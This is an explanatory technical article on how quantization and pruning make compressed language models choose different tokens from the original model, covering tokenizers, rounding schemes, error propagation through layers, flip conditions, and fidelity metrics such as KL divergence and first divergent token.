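# How compression makes language models diverge from the original, and whether the tokenizer makes it worse

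## Background: how a language model chooses its next token and what compression changes

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a score for every piece of text it could add next, based on the text so far, then adds one and repeats the process with the longer text. What it learned in training is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that stay fixed once training ends. Developers usually publish the weights at 16 bits each, so a model with 8 billion weights is a file of about 16 gigabytes. Compression shrinks the file by storing the weights less precisely or removing some of them, so that the model fits on a laptop or an ordinary graphics card.

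A compressed model computes slightly different scores for the possible next tokens, or pieces of text, than the original does. The same token usually still scores highest. When a different one does, the two answers can diverge from that point on, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. Researchers have measured this divergence in several ways but have not settled what makes it larger or smaller. One possible factor is the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.

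### From text to tokens

Tokens are words, parts of words, characters or single bytes, plus a few control symbols that mark things like the end of a text. A tokenizer consists of a fixed list of tokens, called the vocabulary, and a rule for cutting any text into tokens from that list. A tokenizer built from English text would probably cut the unfinished sentence "The soup was too" into four tokens, one per word, with each space attached to the word after it. Every token has an ID number, which the model uses to look up a vector, a long list of numbers that represents the token from then on in place of its letters.

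How the tokenizer splits a word affects what the model has to learn. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "dogs". If the vocabulary has "dog" and "s" as separate tokens, the model can reuse what it learned about "dog" but has to combine it with a plural ending. If "dogs" is a single token, one vector has to represent both the animal and the plural.

Most current tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding, which began as a file compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to words, because translation systems with a fixed list of whole words had no good way to handle a word outside the list. The procedure starts with single characters, finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a body of text, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new symbol, replaces the pair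 everywhere, and repeats. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives a small example. In the string abcababc, the most frequent pair is ab, which occurs three times. Replacing it with d gives dcddc. The most frequent pair is now dc, and replacing it with e gives ede. The two merges shorten the string from eight symbols to three and increase the vocabulary from three entries to five.

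On a large body of text, the same loop merges common words into single tokens and leaves rare words in pieces. The tokenizer can still encode words that never occurred in that text. In a toy example by Sennrich and colleagues, merges learned from "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" split the unseen word "lower" into "low" and "er".

The designer sets the size of the vocabulary by choosing how many merges to run. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues started the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-2 from the 256 possible bytes, so that it could represent any text, and ended with 50,257 tokens. They also blocked merges between letters and punctuation, because the plain algorithm was wasting entries on "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?". Vocabularies have grown since. Meta's Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 has about 152,000 (Singh, Dadwhal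 and Vedak, 2026, *Saying, Not Knowing*), and Google's Gemma 3 has 262,145 (Gubler, 2026, *Tokka-Bench*).

A larger vocabulary tends to reduce the number of tokens needed for a text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Llama 3's tokenizer averages 3.94 characters of English per token, against 3.17 for Llama 2's. A larger vocabulary also needs a longer table of vectors, but in *Solar Open Technical Report*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) consider the overhead negligible for models above 100 billion parameters.

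Fertility, the number of tokens divided by the number of words, is the usual measure of how finely a tokenizer splits text. "The soup was too" has a fertility of 1. Ordinary English has a slightly higher fertility, which Gubler measured at 1.3 with the tokenizer of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. GPT-2's tokenizer, which was built from mostly English text, needed 7.5 tokens for each word of Hindi. Newer tokenizers have narrowed such gaps but not closed them. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) compared translations of the same sentences and found that GPT-5's tokenizer uses about 7.4 times as many tokens for Amharic as for English.

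Vocabulary size and fertility are easy to confuse, so any claim about "the tokenizer" has to specify which it means. Gemma 3's vocabulary is nearly a third larger than gpt-oss's, but in Gubler's test the two averaged almost the same number of bytes per token across languages, 4.30 and 4.25. Fertility also depends a good deal on which languages the vocabulary entries cover.

### From tokens to a choice

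The model passes the four vectors for "The soup was too" through a stack of layers that mix them, and arrives at a single vector h, its internal state at that point in the text. The last matrix of the model, the output layer, turns h into scores. It has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and the raw score of a token v, its logit, is the product of that token's row with h:

z(v) = w(v) · h

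The output layer of the largest Llama 3 model has 128,000 rows of 16,384 numbers each, or about 2.1 billion weights. Every row produces a logit at every step, including the rows for tokens that are unlikely to follow "The soup was too".

A function named softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Baptista and colleagues write it with a temperature τ, a number that the user sets:

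p(v) = exp(z(v)/τ) / Σ exp(z(u)/τ), where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the vocabulary had only four candidates for the next word, with the following invented logits.

| Next token | Logit | Probability at τ = 1 | at τ = 0.5 | at τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 4.0 | 48% | 58% | 38% |
| salty | 3.8 | 39% | 39% | 35% |
| cold | 2.5 | 11% | 3% | 18% |
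| thick | 1.0 | 2% | under 1% | 9% |

Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest score, which here is "hot". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so at temperature 1 it would pick "salty" about four times in ten. Changing the temperature τ changes the probabilities but not the order of the candidates. A low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token, so sampling turns into greedy decoding as τ approaches zero, while a high temperature spreads the probability out.

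The decoder adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again, now on "The soup was too hot". Standard decoding never revises earlier tokens. Baptista and colleagues point out that a greedy choice can therefore rule out a better sentence that begins with a less likely word. But greedy decoding has a large practical advantage for comparing two models. With sampling, two runs of the same model usually produce different text. Greedy decoding makes no random draws, so apart from small numerical differences between runs, any difference in the output must come from the models.

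### Rounding the weights

Quantization stores each weight as a small integer, together with a scale that a group of weights shares. Four bits allow sixteen integers, which run from −8 to 7 in the simplest scheme described in *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026). The software divides a weight w by the scale s and stores the nearest integer q. It then uses s × q in place of w. A common method, which *Divergent Token Metrics* (Deiseroth, Meuer and colleagues, 2023) calls AbsMax rounding, sets the scale so that the largest weight in the group maps to the largest integer. In the group below, the largest weight is 0.70, so the scale is 0.70 / 7 = 0.10.

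| Original weight | Divided by scale | Stored integer | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| −0.33 | −3.3 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.03 |
| 0.14 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

Even these small errors can change the next token. Suppose the four weights are the row for "hot" in a toy output layer, and the internal state h is (4, −3, 0.5, 3.5). The original row gives "hot" a logit of 4.00, as in the earlier table, and the restored row gives 3.75. If the logit for "salty" stays at 3.80, the leading token changes from "hot" to "salty". This is a token flip, and it happens because the error of 0.25 exceeds the original margin of 0.20 between the two tokens. Real rows have thousands of entries whose errors partly cancel, but rounding in all the earlier layers also disturbs h, so a toy calculation is a poor guide to how often flips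 happen.

Engineers can make the errors smaller by using more bits per weight or by choosing the groups more carefully. Under the standard approximation that Kurt uses, the error is spread evenly across one step of the grid, so a step of width Δ gives an error variance of Δ²/12. An extra bit about halves the step, which cuts the variance to about a quarter. The choice of groups matters because a single large weight makes the grid coarser for every other weight in its group. Adding a weight of 7.0 to the group above would make the scale 1.0, so 0.70 would round to 1 and the other three weights would round to 0. Practical schemes therefore give each small group its own scale. The basic formats of llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program for running models on ordinary hardware, use groups of 32. Storing one 16-bit scale per 32 weights adds half a bit to each weight.

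The rounding methods described above use only the weights. Calibrated methods also run sample text through the model to find which rounding errors do the most harm. GPTQ rounds a matrix a few weights at a time and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the error so far, using an approximate Hessian (a matrix of second derivatives) to calculate the adjustments. AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) finds the weights that multiply the largest internal values and scales them up before rounding, which reduces their relative rounding error.

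Many users encounter quantization through GGUF, the llama.cpp file format that stores a model's weights and the metadata needed to run them. Singh and colleagues found over 200,000 GGUF builds on the Hugging Face Hub, a public repository of models. They report that Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, downloads a version labeled Q4_K_M by default for several well-known models. Q4 stands for a nominal four bits per weight. K refers to the "K-quant" family, which arranges weights in blocks of 256, divided into smaller groups that each have their own scale. M means medium, between the small (S) and large (L) variants.

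The four bits are nominal. Kurt's Q4_K_M build of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 69.41 percent smaller than the 16-bit file, which works out to about 4.9 bits per weight (his text gives 4.5). The excess comes partly from the scales and partly from K-quant recipes, which store sensitive matrices, including the output layer, at higher precision than the rest. According to Debian's manual page for the conversion tool, *llama-quantize*, users can also leave the output layer unquantized. Two four-bit files of the same model may therefore differ in the output layer, which ranks the tokens.

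Pruning removes weights, whereas quantization rounds them. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, often the smallest ones, and structured pruning removes whole layers or dimensions. Deiseroth and colleagues noted in 2023 that models pruned in a single step, especially those that had lost more than 70 percent of their weights, still needed further training to be usable.

### As good as the original, or the same as the original?

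The most common check on a compressed model is perplexity. The tester takes a text that people wrote, records the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the logarithms over all N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p)

Lower perplexity is better. If a text has two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, the same as for a model that gave four tokens equal probability each time. Perplexity is averaged over tokens, so it is not directly comparable between models with different tokenizers. It is most useful for comparing versions of one model.

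Kurt measured a perplexity of 7.32 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 16 bits, on a standard collection of Wikipedia text, and 7.56 for the Q4_K_M build. The average score on five benchmarks, which ranged from school mathematics to following instructions, fell from 69.47 to 69.15. On this evidence, the compressed model's quality is almost as good as the original's, but we can learn little from either figure about its fidelity, which is whether it behaves the same way as the original.

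Perplexity can miss a change in the model's top choice because it depends only on the probability of the token that the human author wrote. If the author wrote "The soup was too cold", the original and the compressed model can both give "cold" a probability of 11 percent and earn the same score, while one ranks "hot" first and the other "salty". Benchmark averages can also hide changes, because a question that goes from wrong to right cancels one that goes from right to wrong. One of Kurt's builds, in a five-bit format named Q5_0, scored above the original, at 69.92, though Kurt warns that this may be noise. The difference is at most a small gain in quality, but every changed answer still counts against fidelity.

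For this reason, Deiseroth and colleagues argue that a compressed model should be judged against the original model's output rather than human text. Practice has partly moved in this direction. The llama.cpp documentation lists perplexity and KL divergence as two usual measures of the loss from quantization. Perplexity measures quality, while KL divergence measures fidelity by comparing the two models' probabilities directly.

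A compressed model that reproduces every token of the original is exactly as good, but low fidelity doesn't necessarily make it worse. In a made-up story, for example, the soup can be salty even if the original model described it differently. Low fidelity matters most when somebody has tested the original and relies on those results for the compressed version. This appears to be the normal situation. Developers publish their test results in a model card, and Singh and colleagues know of no standard model card that gives results for the quantized builds next to those for the full-precision model.

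## Theory: how a rounding error becomes a different token

Quantization slightly changes almost every weight in a model. Whether the next token changes depends on how much of the error reaches the logits and how close the two highest logits were originally. The theory describes both fairly well for a single token at about four bits per weight, but it is much less useful for very coarse rounding, such as two bits.

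### How the error travels through the layers

The layers of a language model are grouped into blocks, and each block computes an update from the model's internal state and adds it to that state. In a quantized model, the update is wrong because the block's own weights have changed and because the state already contains errors from earlier blocks. Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights, has 64 blocks, so the errors could build up badly.

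In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) gave the same text to the original and quantized models and compared their internal states after every block. They quantized the weights to NVFP4, a 4-bit format in which every 16 weights share a scale, using plain rounding without calibration. They kept the output layer at 16 bits.

Call the error that a block inherits e, and the error in the block's own update d. The error after the block is e + d, and its squared length is

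|e + d|² = |e|² + |d|² + 2 (e · d)

The last term depends on the angle between the two errors. Suppose e has length 3 and d has length 2. If they are at right angles, the combined error has length 3.6. If they are at 120 degrees, d partly cancels e and the combined error has length 2.6, so the block has reduced the total error even though it added an error of its own.

Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so without special structure the last term should be near zero. Chen and colleagues found this in a copy of Qwen3-32B with random, untrained weights. In the trained model, the last term was mostly negative. Over the first 48 blocks, it canceled 50.2 percent of what the new errors would otherwise have added to the squared length.

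Training must produce much of the robustness to 4-bit rounding, even though nobody trained the model on rounded weights. Rounding was equally accurate in the trained model and the one with random weights, with a relative error of about 9.5 percent per weight matrix. But the error in the final internal state was 5.5 times larger in the random model, or 6.7 times larger relative to the size of the state, so accurate rounding alone can't explain the robustness. In two other model families, OLMo3 and Pythia, the cancellation was close to zero at the start of training and clear by the end. Chen and colleagues leave open why training has this effect.

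They did find which part of the error causes the cancellation, by splitting d into the part that comes directly from the block's rounded weights and the part that comes from the block's response to a wrong input. The two parts were of similar size, but the response accounted for 99.9 percent of the cancellation. A block partly undoes the errors it receives, while its own rounding errors point in no particular direction relative to them. This may be why the curve was nearly the same whether the weights were quantized with plain rounding, GPTQ or AWQ.

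Chen and colleagues tested whether the cancellation limits the error by removing it. In blocks 17 to 48, they rotated each new error to be perpendicular to the inherited one, keeping its length the same. This made the relative error at the final block 2.94 times larger. When they instead reversed every new error that opposed the inherited one, the relative error became 8.41 times larger. Both changes also moved the output probabilities much further from the original model's. This is better evidence than a correlation, but no real model would produce the edited internal states, so part of the increase may come from later blocks handling such states badly.

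Smaller models seem to benefit less. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, describe the same process with a different formula:

error after a block ≈ G × inherited error + new error

Here G is the block's gain, and each error is squared and divided by the squared size of the internal state. A block shrinks the error it inherits if its gain is below 1 and amplifies it if its gain is above 1. Small differences in gain compound over many blocks. An early error would grow 17-fold over 30 blocks with a gain of 1.1, while 30 blocks with a gain of 0.95 would leave about a fifth of it. Zhou and colleagues measured the gains in five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, at 3 bits. The smaller models amplified the error throughout the middle layers, while the larger ones mostly passed it on unchanged or shrank it slightly. The larger models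 also tended to introduce less new error in each block.

### What the output layer does with the error

Despite the cancellation, the error in Qwen3-32B's final state was on average about a quarter as long as the state itself in Chen and colleagues' tests on three kinds of text. Nearly all of it was a change of direction. At the input of the output layer, the quantized model's vector pointed 12.5 degrees away from the original's, while its length differed by only 3.7 percent. A change of length alone would multiply every logit by the same positive number, so only the change of direction can alter their ranking.

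A token's logit z depends on the angle θ between its row w in the output layer and the internal state h:

z = |w| × |h| × cos θ

The 12.5-degree rotation changed the angle to the average row by only 0.16 degrees, because the vector h can rotate in thousands of independent directions and almost none of them lead straight toward or away from any given row. If the direction of the rotation is random, the expected change in θ is the rotation times √(2/(π(d − 1))), where d is the number of dimensions. For Qwen3-32B, the formula predicts a change about 90 times smaller than the rotation, and the measured change was 79 times smaller.

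The same geometry makes the logits of high-ranked tokens change by a smaller fraction. For a small rotation, the relative change in a logit is proportional to tan θ, where θ is the angle between h and the token's row, and this angle tends to be smaller for high-ranked tokens. At hypothetical angles of 60 and 85 degrees, tan θ is 1.7 and 11.4, so the relative change is almost seven times as large at the wider angle. In the real models, Chen and colleagues found that relative errors in the logits grew toward the lower ranks, as did changes in log probability.

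This protection is weaker than it sounds because it is relative to the size of the logit, while the ranking of two tokens depends on the absolute difference between their logits. For rows of equal length, the absolute change is proportional to sin θ, which is 0.87 at 60 degrees and 1.00 at 85 degrees. The geometry therefore does little to protect a token with a tiny lead, however high its logit is.

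That helps explain a contrast in Chen and colleagues' results. Quantizing Qwen3-32B to 4 bits lowered accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks by an average of 0.43 percentage points, with most of the drop on a single benchmark, and two of the six scores rose. Yet the top-ranked token changed at 10.7 percent of positions in web text, 12.7 percent in Wikipedia text and 8.3 percent in solutions to school mathematics problems. The benchmarks only require the model to rank a few fixed answers, whereas the flip rate counts every position, including the many where two words would do equally well. The flip rates come from a model with an unrounded output layer, and rounding that layer as well adds another source of error.

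### When the top token changes

Let a be the original's top token and b any other token, and let Δz be the change that quantization makes to a logit. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give the exact condition for a token flip, leaving aside exact ties. The top token changes if and only if, for some b,

Δz(b) − Δz(a) > z(a) − z(b)

The left side is the change in the gap between the two tokens, and the right side is the original gap, which for the runner-up is the margin. The condition follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds for any kind of error in any model. An error can't cause a flip if it raises all logits equally or moves every logit by less than half the margin.

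In each of the three cases below, quantization lowers the first token's logit by 0.15 and raises the second token's by 0.10, so the gap shifts by 0.25 in the second token's favor. The probabilities cover only these two tokens.

| Original logits | Logits after quantization | Margin | Probability of the first token | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 and 9.8 | 9.85 and 9.90 | 0.2 | 55% → 49% | changes |
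| 10.0 and 9.7 | 9.85 and 9.80 | 0.3 | 57% → 51% | stays |
| 10.0 and 5.0 | 9.85 and 5.10 | 5.0 | 99.3% → 99.1% | stays |

In each of the first two rows, the first token loses about six percentage points of probability, but greedy decoding switches tokens only in the first row, where the gap crosses zero. At a margin of 5, the same shift has almost no effect on the probabilities or the greedy choice.

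The two-way probability is 1/(1 + exp(−gap)), a smooth curve whose slope is never more than 1/4, so shifting the gap by 0.25 changes the probability by at most about six percentage points. Greedy decoding uses only the sign of the gap, so its output changes only when the gap crosses zero. Sampling at a low temperature comes close to this behavior. At a temperature of 0.1, the error in the first row lowers the first token's probability from 88 to 38 percent.

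Under greedy decoding, compression therefore leaves the chosen token unchanged at most steps and replaces it at the others. Even small changes in the probabilities can thus cause a mismatch when a program expects new answers to match saved ones exactly. If the margin was small, the new token is one that the original scored almost as highly, and it often reads just as well, but it may mean something different. If the original gave "safe" and "unsafe" nearly equal scores, a tiny error can swap them, and a single changed token can alter the rest of the answer.

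With sampling, the same error only changes how likely each token is to be picked. In the first row, the original would pick the first token about 55 times in 100 and the quantized model about 49 times. One sampled answer from each model shows very little of this difference, so measuring it requires comparing the probabilities directly or collecting many samples.

### How much depends on the margin

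Du and colleagues have the clearest evidence that the margin matters, although they did not study compression. They ran TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, in two common 16-bit number formats that round differently. Greedy decoding produced different text for 59 of 100 mathematics problems. The error inside the layers was about the same size whether or not the outputs diverged, but the median margin was about 0.00001 at the point of divergence and 5.9 at comparable points in the answers that agreed. In 30 of the 59 cases, the top two logits were exactly tied in one of the formats.

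Du and colleagues recomputed the output layer at higher precision whenever the margin fell below 0.001, which raised the number of identical answers from 41 to 63. However, when they rounded every linear layer to an 8-bit format, the repair recovered only one percentage point because errors from the earlier layers dominated. For compressed models, the size of the error therefore matters as well as the margin.

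As a simple model, suppose the shift in the gap is random and follows a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.25. A token with a margin of 0.02 then loses its lead 47 percent of the time. The chance falls to 21 percent at a margin of 0.2, 2 percent at 0.5, and about one in 30,000 at 1. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) tested a curve of this kind on two diffusion language models, which fill in several positions at a time instead of writing from left to right. With weights and intermediate values both at 4 bits, choices with a margin below 0.1 changed 47 percent of the time in one model and 51 percent in the other. After being fitted to the data, the curve differed from the observed rates by less than one percentage point on average.

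The flip rate over a whole text follows from how many positions are close to a tie. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, derives the approximation

flip rate ≈ ½ × (density of margins near zero) × (average size of the shift in the gap)

The density is the share of positions per unit of margin. If 2 percent of positions have a margin below 0.1, the density is 0.2, and an average shift of 0.25 gives a flip rate of 2.5 percent. Only a shift that narrows the margin can cause a flip, and the factor of ½ assumes that half of shifts do. In Felicio's measurements on compressed copies of open models, shifts narrowed the margin in a median of 50.4 percent of close cases. The formula's predictions were typically within 9 percent of the measured flip rate on each of five collections of text.

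The density of margins depends on the original model and the text, not on the compression, so one build can have quite different flip rates on different material. Mathematics solutions contain many near-certain tokens, which fits the lower flip rate that Chen and colleagues found there. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) gives a more extreme example, from a small model that chooses between options instead of writing text. Only 4 percent of the items from its own task family had a margin below 1, against 59 percent of the items from public test sets. This difference explained much of why the same compression changed more decisions on the public sets. A tokenizer could make flips more frequent only by putting more positions near a tie or by making the shifts larger, which are the two factors in Felicio's formula.

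Deliberately changing the margins also changes the number of flips. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, trained a model with a penalty on small margins between its top two tokens. They were addressing a different numerical error, which arises when a server processes a prompt together with varying numbers of other prompts. Token flips fell by 35 percent, and accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The remaining flips still happened at small margins, with a median of 0.125. The 35 percent reduction may not hold for quantization, but the condition for a flip is the same.

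### Where the theory breaks down

The flip condition is exact for errors of any size. The estimates built on it assume that errors are small, that shifts narrow the gap as often as they widen it, and that the internal state rotates in no preferred direction. They also apply to one token at a time, with both models given the same preceding text.

Some positions violate these assumptions even at 4 bits. Chen and colleagues excluded 0.28 percent of positions from their analysis of the cancellation because the length of the quantized model's internal state differed from the original's by more than 50 percent at some block. With those positions included, the cancellation removed on average 30.4 percent of new relative error, down from 50.4 percent. Some, but not all, of these positions led to a badly wrong prediction.

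The assumption about the direction of the shifts becomes less accurate as the rounding gets coarser. In the small model of *Sirius-Tiamat*, the margin after rounding was roughly the old margin plus a constant. At 8 bits the constant was −0.02, and the old margin predicted the new one almost perfectly. At 3 bits the constant was −1.23, so rounding mostly narrowed the margins, and the old margin explained only 39 percent of the variation in the new one. Large errors can also lift a third token above the top two, which the margin between those two does not capture. At 2 bits, Felicio found that 94 to 100 percent of top choices changed, so knowing which of them were close is of little use.

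In a second paper, *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that 2-bit failure differs from 4-bit failure in kind as well as in size. They studied how Llama-3.1-8B recalls facts, such as the capital of a country, after GPTQ quantization. When the 4-bit model got a fact wrong, the right answer usually still ranked among its top five tokens, which they call signal degradation. In the 2-bit model, they found what they call computation collapse, in which the right answer fell thousands of places and the output was often just a common word such as "the".

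The error in the 4-bit model looked much like random noise. Its similarity to the main directions of the original model's internal states was only about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the 2-bit model the similarity was about 0.8, so the error directly disturbed the features that carry the information. Over 30 percent of the gates, the values that turn individual units on or off, had the wrong sign.

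Zhou and colleagues then tried to repair both models. Inserting the original model's internal state at the right point restored many of the 4-bit model's lost answers, but the 2-bit layers failed even with correct input. Rounding only the first two layers to 2 bits and leaving the other 30 at 16 bits cut accuracy from 100 to 42 percent on facts that the 4-bit model still recalled. A model in this state does not correct inherited errors as Chen and colleagues describe, and its margins are now only weakly related to the original's.

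The number of bits is only a rough guide to where the small-error theory stops working. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* reports how much of their above-chance benchmark performance the Qwen3 models kept after GPTQ quantization:

| Bits per weight | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.7% | 100.8% | 100.1% | 100.2% | 100.1% |
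| 4 | 70.8% | 80.7% | 95.4% | 95.9% | 98.1% |
| 3 | 30.6% | 44.2% | 72.4% | 81.2% | 87.9% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 3.6% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 8.4% |

All five models kept their full performance at 8 bits and lost nearly all of it at 2 bits. Model size made a large difference only at 3 and 4 bits, where the smallest model kept less of its performance at 4 bits than the largest did at 3.

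## Same-text comparisons: how often the compressed model would choose differently

A token flips when compression shifts the gap between two logits by more than the gap itself. To measure how often that happens, researchers give the original and compressed models the same text and compare their predictions at every position. In this procedure, called teacher forcing, both models predict each token from the preceding tokens in the text, regardless of what they predicted earlier.

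The original model usually writes the text. The tester has it answer a prompt with greedy decoding, then runs the compressed model over the finished answer. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, explain why the text has to stay fixed. If the compressed model wrote its own answer, one different token would change everything after it, and nobody could tell whether a later difference came from rounding or from the changed text. The method is fast because a model can score a finished text in one pass instead of generating it token by token.

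### Measuring the disagreement

At a given position, let p(v) be the probability that the original gives to token v, and q(v) the probability that the compressed model gives to it. Two common measures compare the whole distributions:

total variation = ½ × Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

KL divergence = Σ p(v) × log(p(v)/q(v))

Both sums run over the vocabulary, and testers report the average over all positions. Both measures are zero when the two models assign identical probabilities. KL divergence is in nats when computed with natural logarithms.

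The flip rate is the share of positions where p and q have different top-ranked tokens. Deiseroth and colleagues count the flips in an answer and call this the "share of divergent tokens", although it is a count rather than a fraction. Their "first divergent token" metric is the number of tokens that match before the first flip.

Suppose the original's answer is four tokens long, and only two candidates have any probability at each position.

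| Position | Original | Compressed model | Total variation | KL divergence | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90%, 10% | 88%, 12% | 0.02 | 0.0020 | no |
| 2 | 99%, 1% | 99%, 1% | 0 | 0 | no |
| 3 | 55%, 45% | 49%, 51% | 0.06 | 0.0072 | yes |
| 4 | 70%, 30% | 66%, 34% | 0.04 | 0.0036 | no |
| Average | | | 0.03 | 0.0032 | 25% |

The share of divergent tokens is 1 and the first divergent token is 2. With greedy decoding, the compressed model's own answer would first differ from the original's at that token, because the two texts are identical until then.

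Total variation is the easiest of these measures to interpret. A value of 0.03 means that 3 percent of the probability must move between tokens to turn one distribution into the other. Helcig and colleagues subtract total variation from 1 and call the result the expected acceptance rate. This is the chance that the two models sample the same token when their random draws are linked to make them agree as often as possible. With independent draws, even two identical models would often pick different tokens.

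A compressed model's benchmark score can barely change even when total variation is large. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested a 4-bit build of Teuken-7B on questions about everyday physics. Accuracy fell only from 68.9 to 68.7 percent, but total variation was 0.56. The paper also proves that grouping tokens into answers can reduce total variation but never increase it, so scores for a few answers can miss large changes in token probabilities. Accuracy depended on the probability of each whole answer, while total variation was measured only at the first token after the prompt, where a model could begin in many ways. The 0.56 is therefore not comparable with an average over a long text.

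KL divergence has no upper limit, and a few tokens to which the compressed model gives almost no probability can dominate it. Swapping p and q also changes its value. *TempQuant* (2026) shows that the two directions disagree mainly on flipped tokens. Lowering the compressed model's temperature at such a position gives the wrong token more probability. This raises the usual KL divergence, because the original's top token loses probability, but lowers the reversed one, because the compressed model puts less probability on tokens that are unlikely under the original. When *TempQuant* tuned the temperature of a 3-bit model, the usual direction gave temperatures between 1.09 and 1.22, and the reversed direction gave temperatures between 0.15 and 0.20.

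Small KL divergences are also hard to compute accurately. At position 1 in the table, the formula subtracts 0.0182 from 0.0202 to get 0.0020, so a small rounding error in either term has a large effect on the result. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the standard KL function in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, on two 8-bit versions of a Qwen2.5 model. With 16-bit numbers, the function understated the average KL divergence by 19.0 and 4.4 percent, respectively. It also gave negative values for 30.2 and 12.3 percent of tokens, although a KL divergence can't be negative. The errors were worst for the compressed models closest to the original. Yang and colleagues removed the errors by computing the divergence from the logits with a rearranged formula.

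### Why perplexity was not enough

Deiseroth and colleagues proposed the two token-counting measures in November 2023, when perplexity and benchmark averages were the usual checks on a compressed model. They proved that two sets of logits can have almost the same perplexity on a text but a different top token at every position.

The proof constructs an example from logits whose top two values differ by less than a small number δ at every position. It adds δ to the runner-up's logit at each position and leaves the other logits unchanged, which moves the runner-up into first place everywhere. Perplexity changes smoothly with the logits, so a small enough δ makes the difference in perplexity arbitrarily small.

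This proves only what is possible. It requires a near-tie at every position, and real models are nearly certain of many tokens. Still, it shows that no perplexity score, however close to the original's, can guarantee matching output.

Perplexity works better as a check if the text is the original's own greedy output. A compressed model can rank another token above the original's choice only if it gives that choice a probability of at most one half, and every such token adds at least log 2 to the sum of negative log probabilities. A low perplexity therefore limits the number of flips, to at most 13 in 100 tokens if the perplexity is 1.1. But a high perplexity doesn't show that there are any flips, because a model can be unsure of every token and still rank the original's choice first each time.

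Deiseroth and colleagues also compared the measures on Llama-2-7B. One compressed version used LLM.int8(), which rounds most values to 8 bits but keeps unusually large ones at 16 bits, and another used GPTQ at 4 bits.

| Version of Llama-2-7B | Perplexity | Benchmark average | Mean first divergent token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.472 | 50.79 | |
| LLM.int8() | 5.505 | 50.81 | 36.1 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 5.665 | 48.34 | 11.1 |

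LLM.int8() raised perplexity by 0.6 percent and barely changed the benchmark average, but its output matched the original's for an average of only 36 tokens, or one or two sentences. The position of the first divergent token was also a better guide than perplexity to which of the model's matrices could safely go to 8 bits. Choosing 150 matrices by perplexity gave a model with a mean first divergent token of 46.3 and a perplexity of 5.500, while choosing them by first divergent token gave 71.7 and 5.489. These figures are mainly of historical interest because the model and both rounding methods are several years old.

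### Which tokens change

Flips are very unevenly spread. If they were equally likely at every position, a mean first divergent token of 11.1 would imply a flip rate of about 8 percent. *Precision on Demand* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, on 36,724 tokens of solutions to school mathematics problems. It compared a 4-bit version with an 8-bit version rather than with the 16-bit original. The flip rate was 3.79 percent. Evenly spread flips at this rate would put the median first divergence after about 18 tokens, but the actual median was token 2.

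The opening of an answer can probably be worded in more ways than the calculation that follows. In one solution, the 8-bit version began a list of facts with "Billy helps", where the 4-bit version's top choice was "Billy can". Khan and colleagues found that about 94 percent of all flips occurred in the 15 percent of positions where the 4-bit version's margins were smallest, as the theory predicts.

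Measurements on reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, fit this pattern. *ReQAT* (2026) sorted over 1.5 million generated tokens by how uncertain the model was. The model was nearly certain about most digits and mathematical operators, while the uncertain tokens were often connecting phrases. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer, but They Do Not* (2026), the 50 tokens with the lowest average KL divergence under quantization are nearly all digits, brackets, single letters and formatting commands.

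Compression can lower a confident token's probability without changing the model's top choice. *ReQAT* found that 4-bit quantization tends to flatten the distribution, making the top token less likely and the alternatives more likely. If the probability of a correct digit falls from 99 to 97 percent, greedy decoding still picks it, but sampling becomes three times as likely to pick a wrong one. Total variation includes this change, but the flip rate does not.

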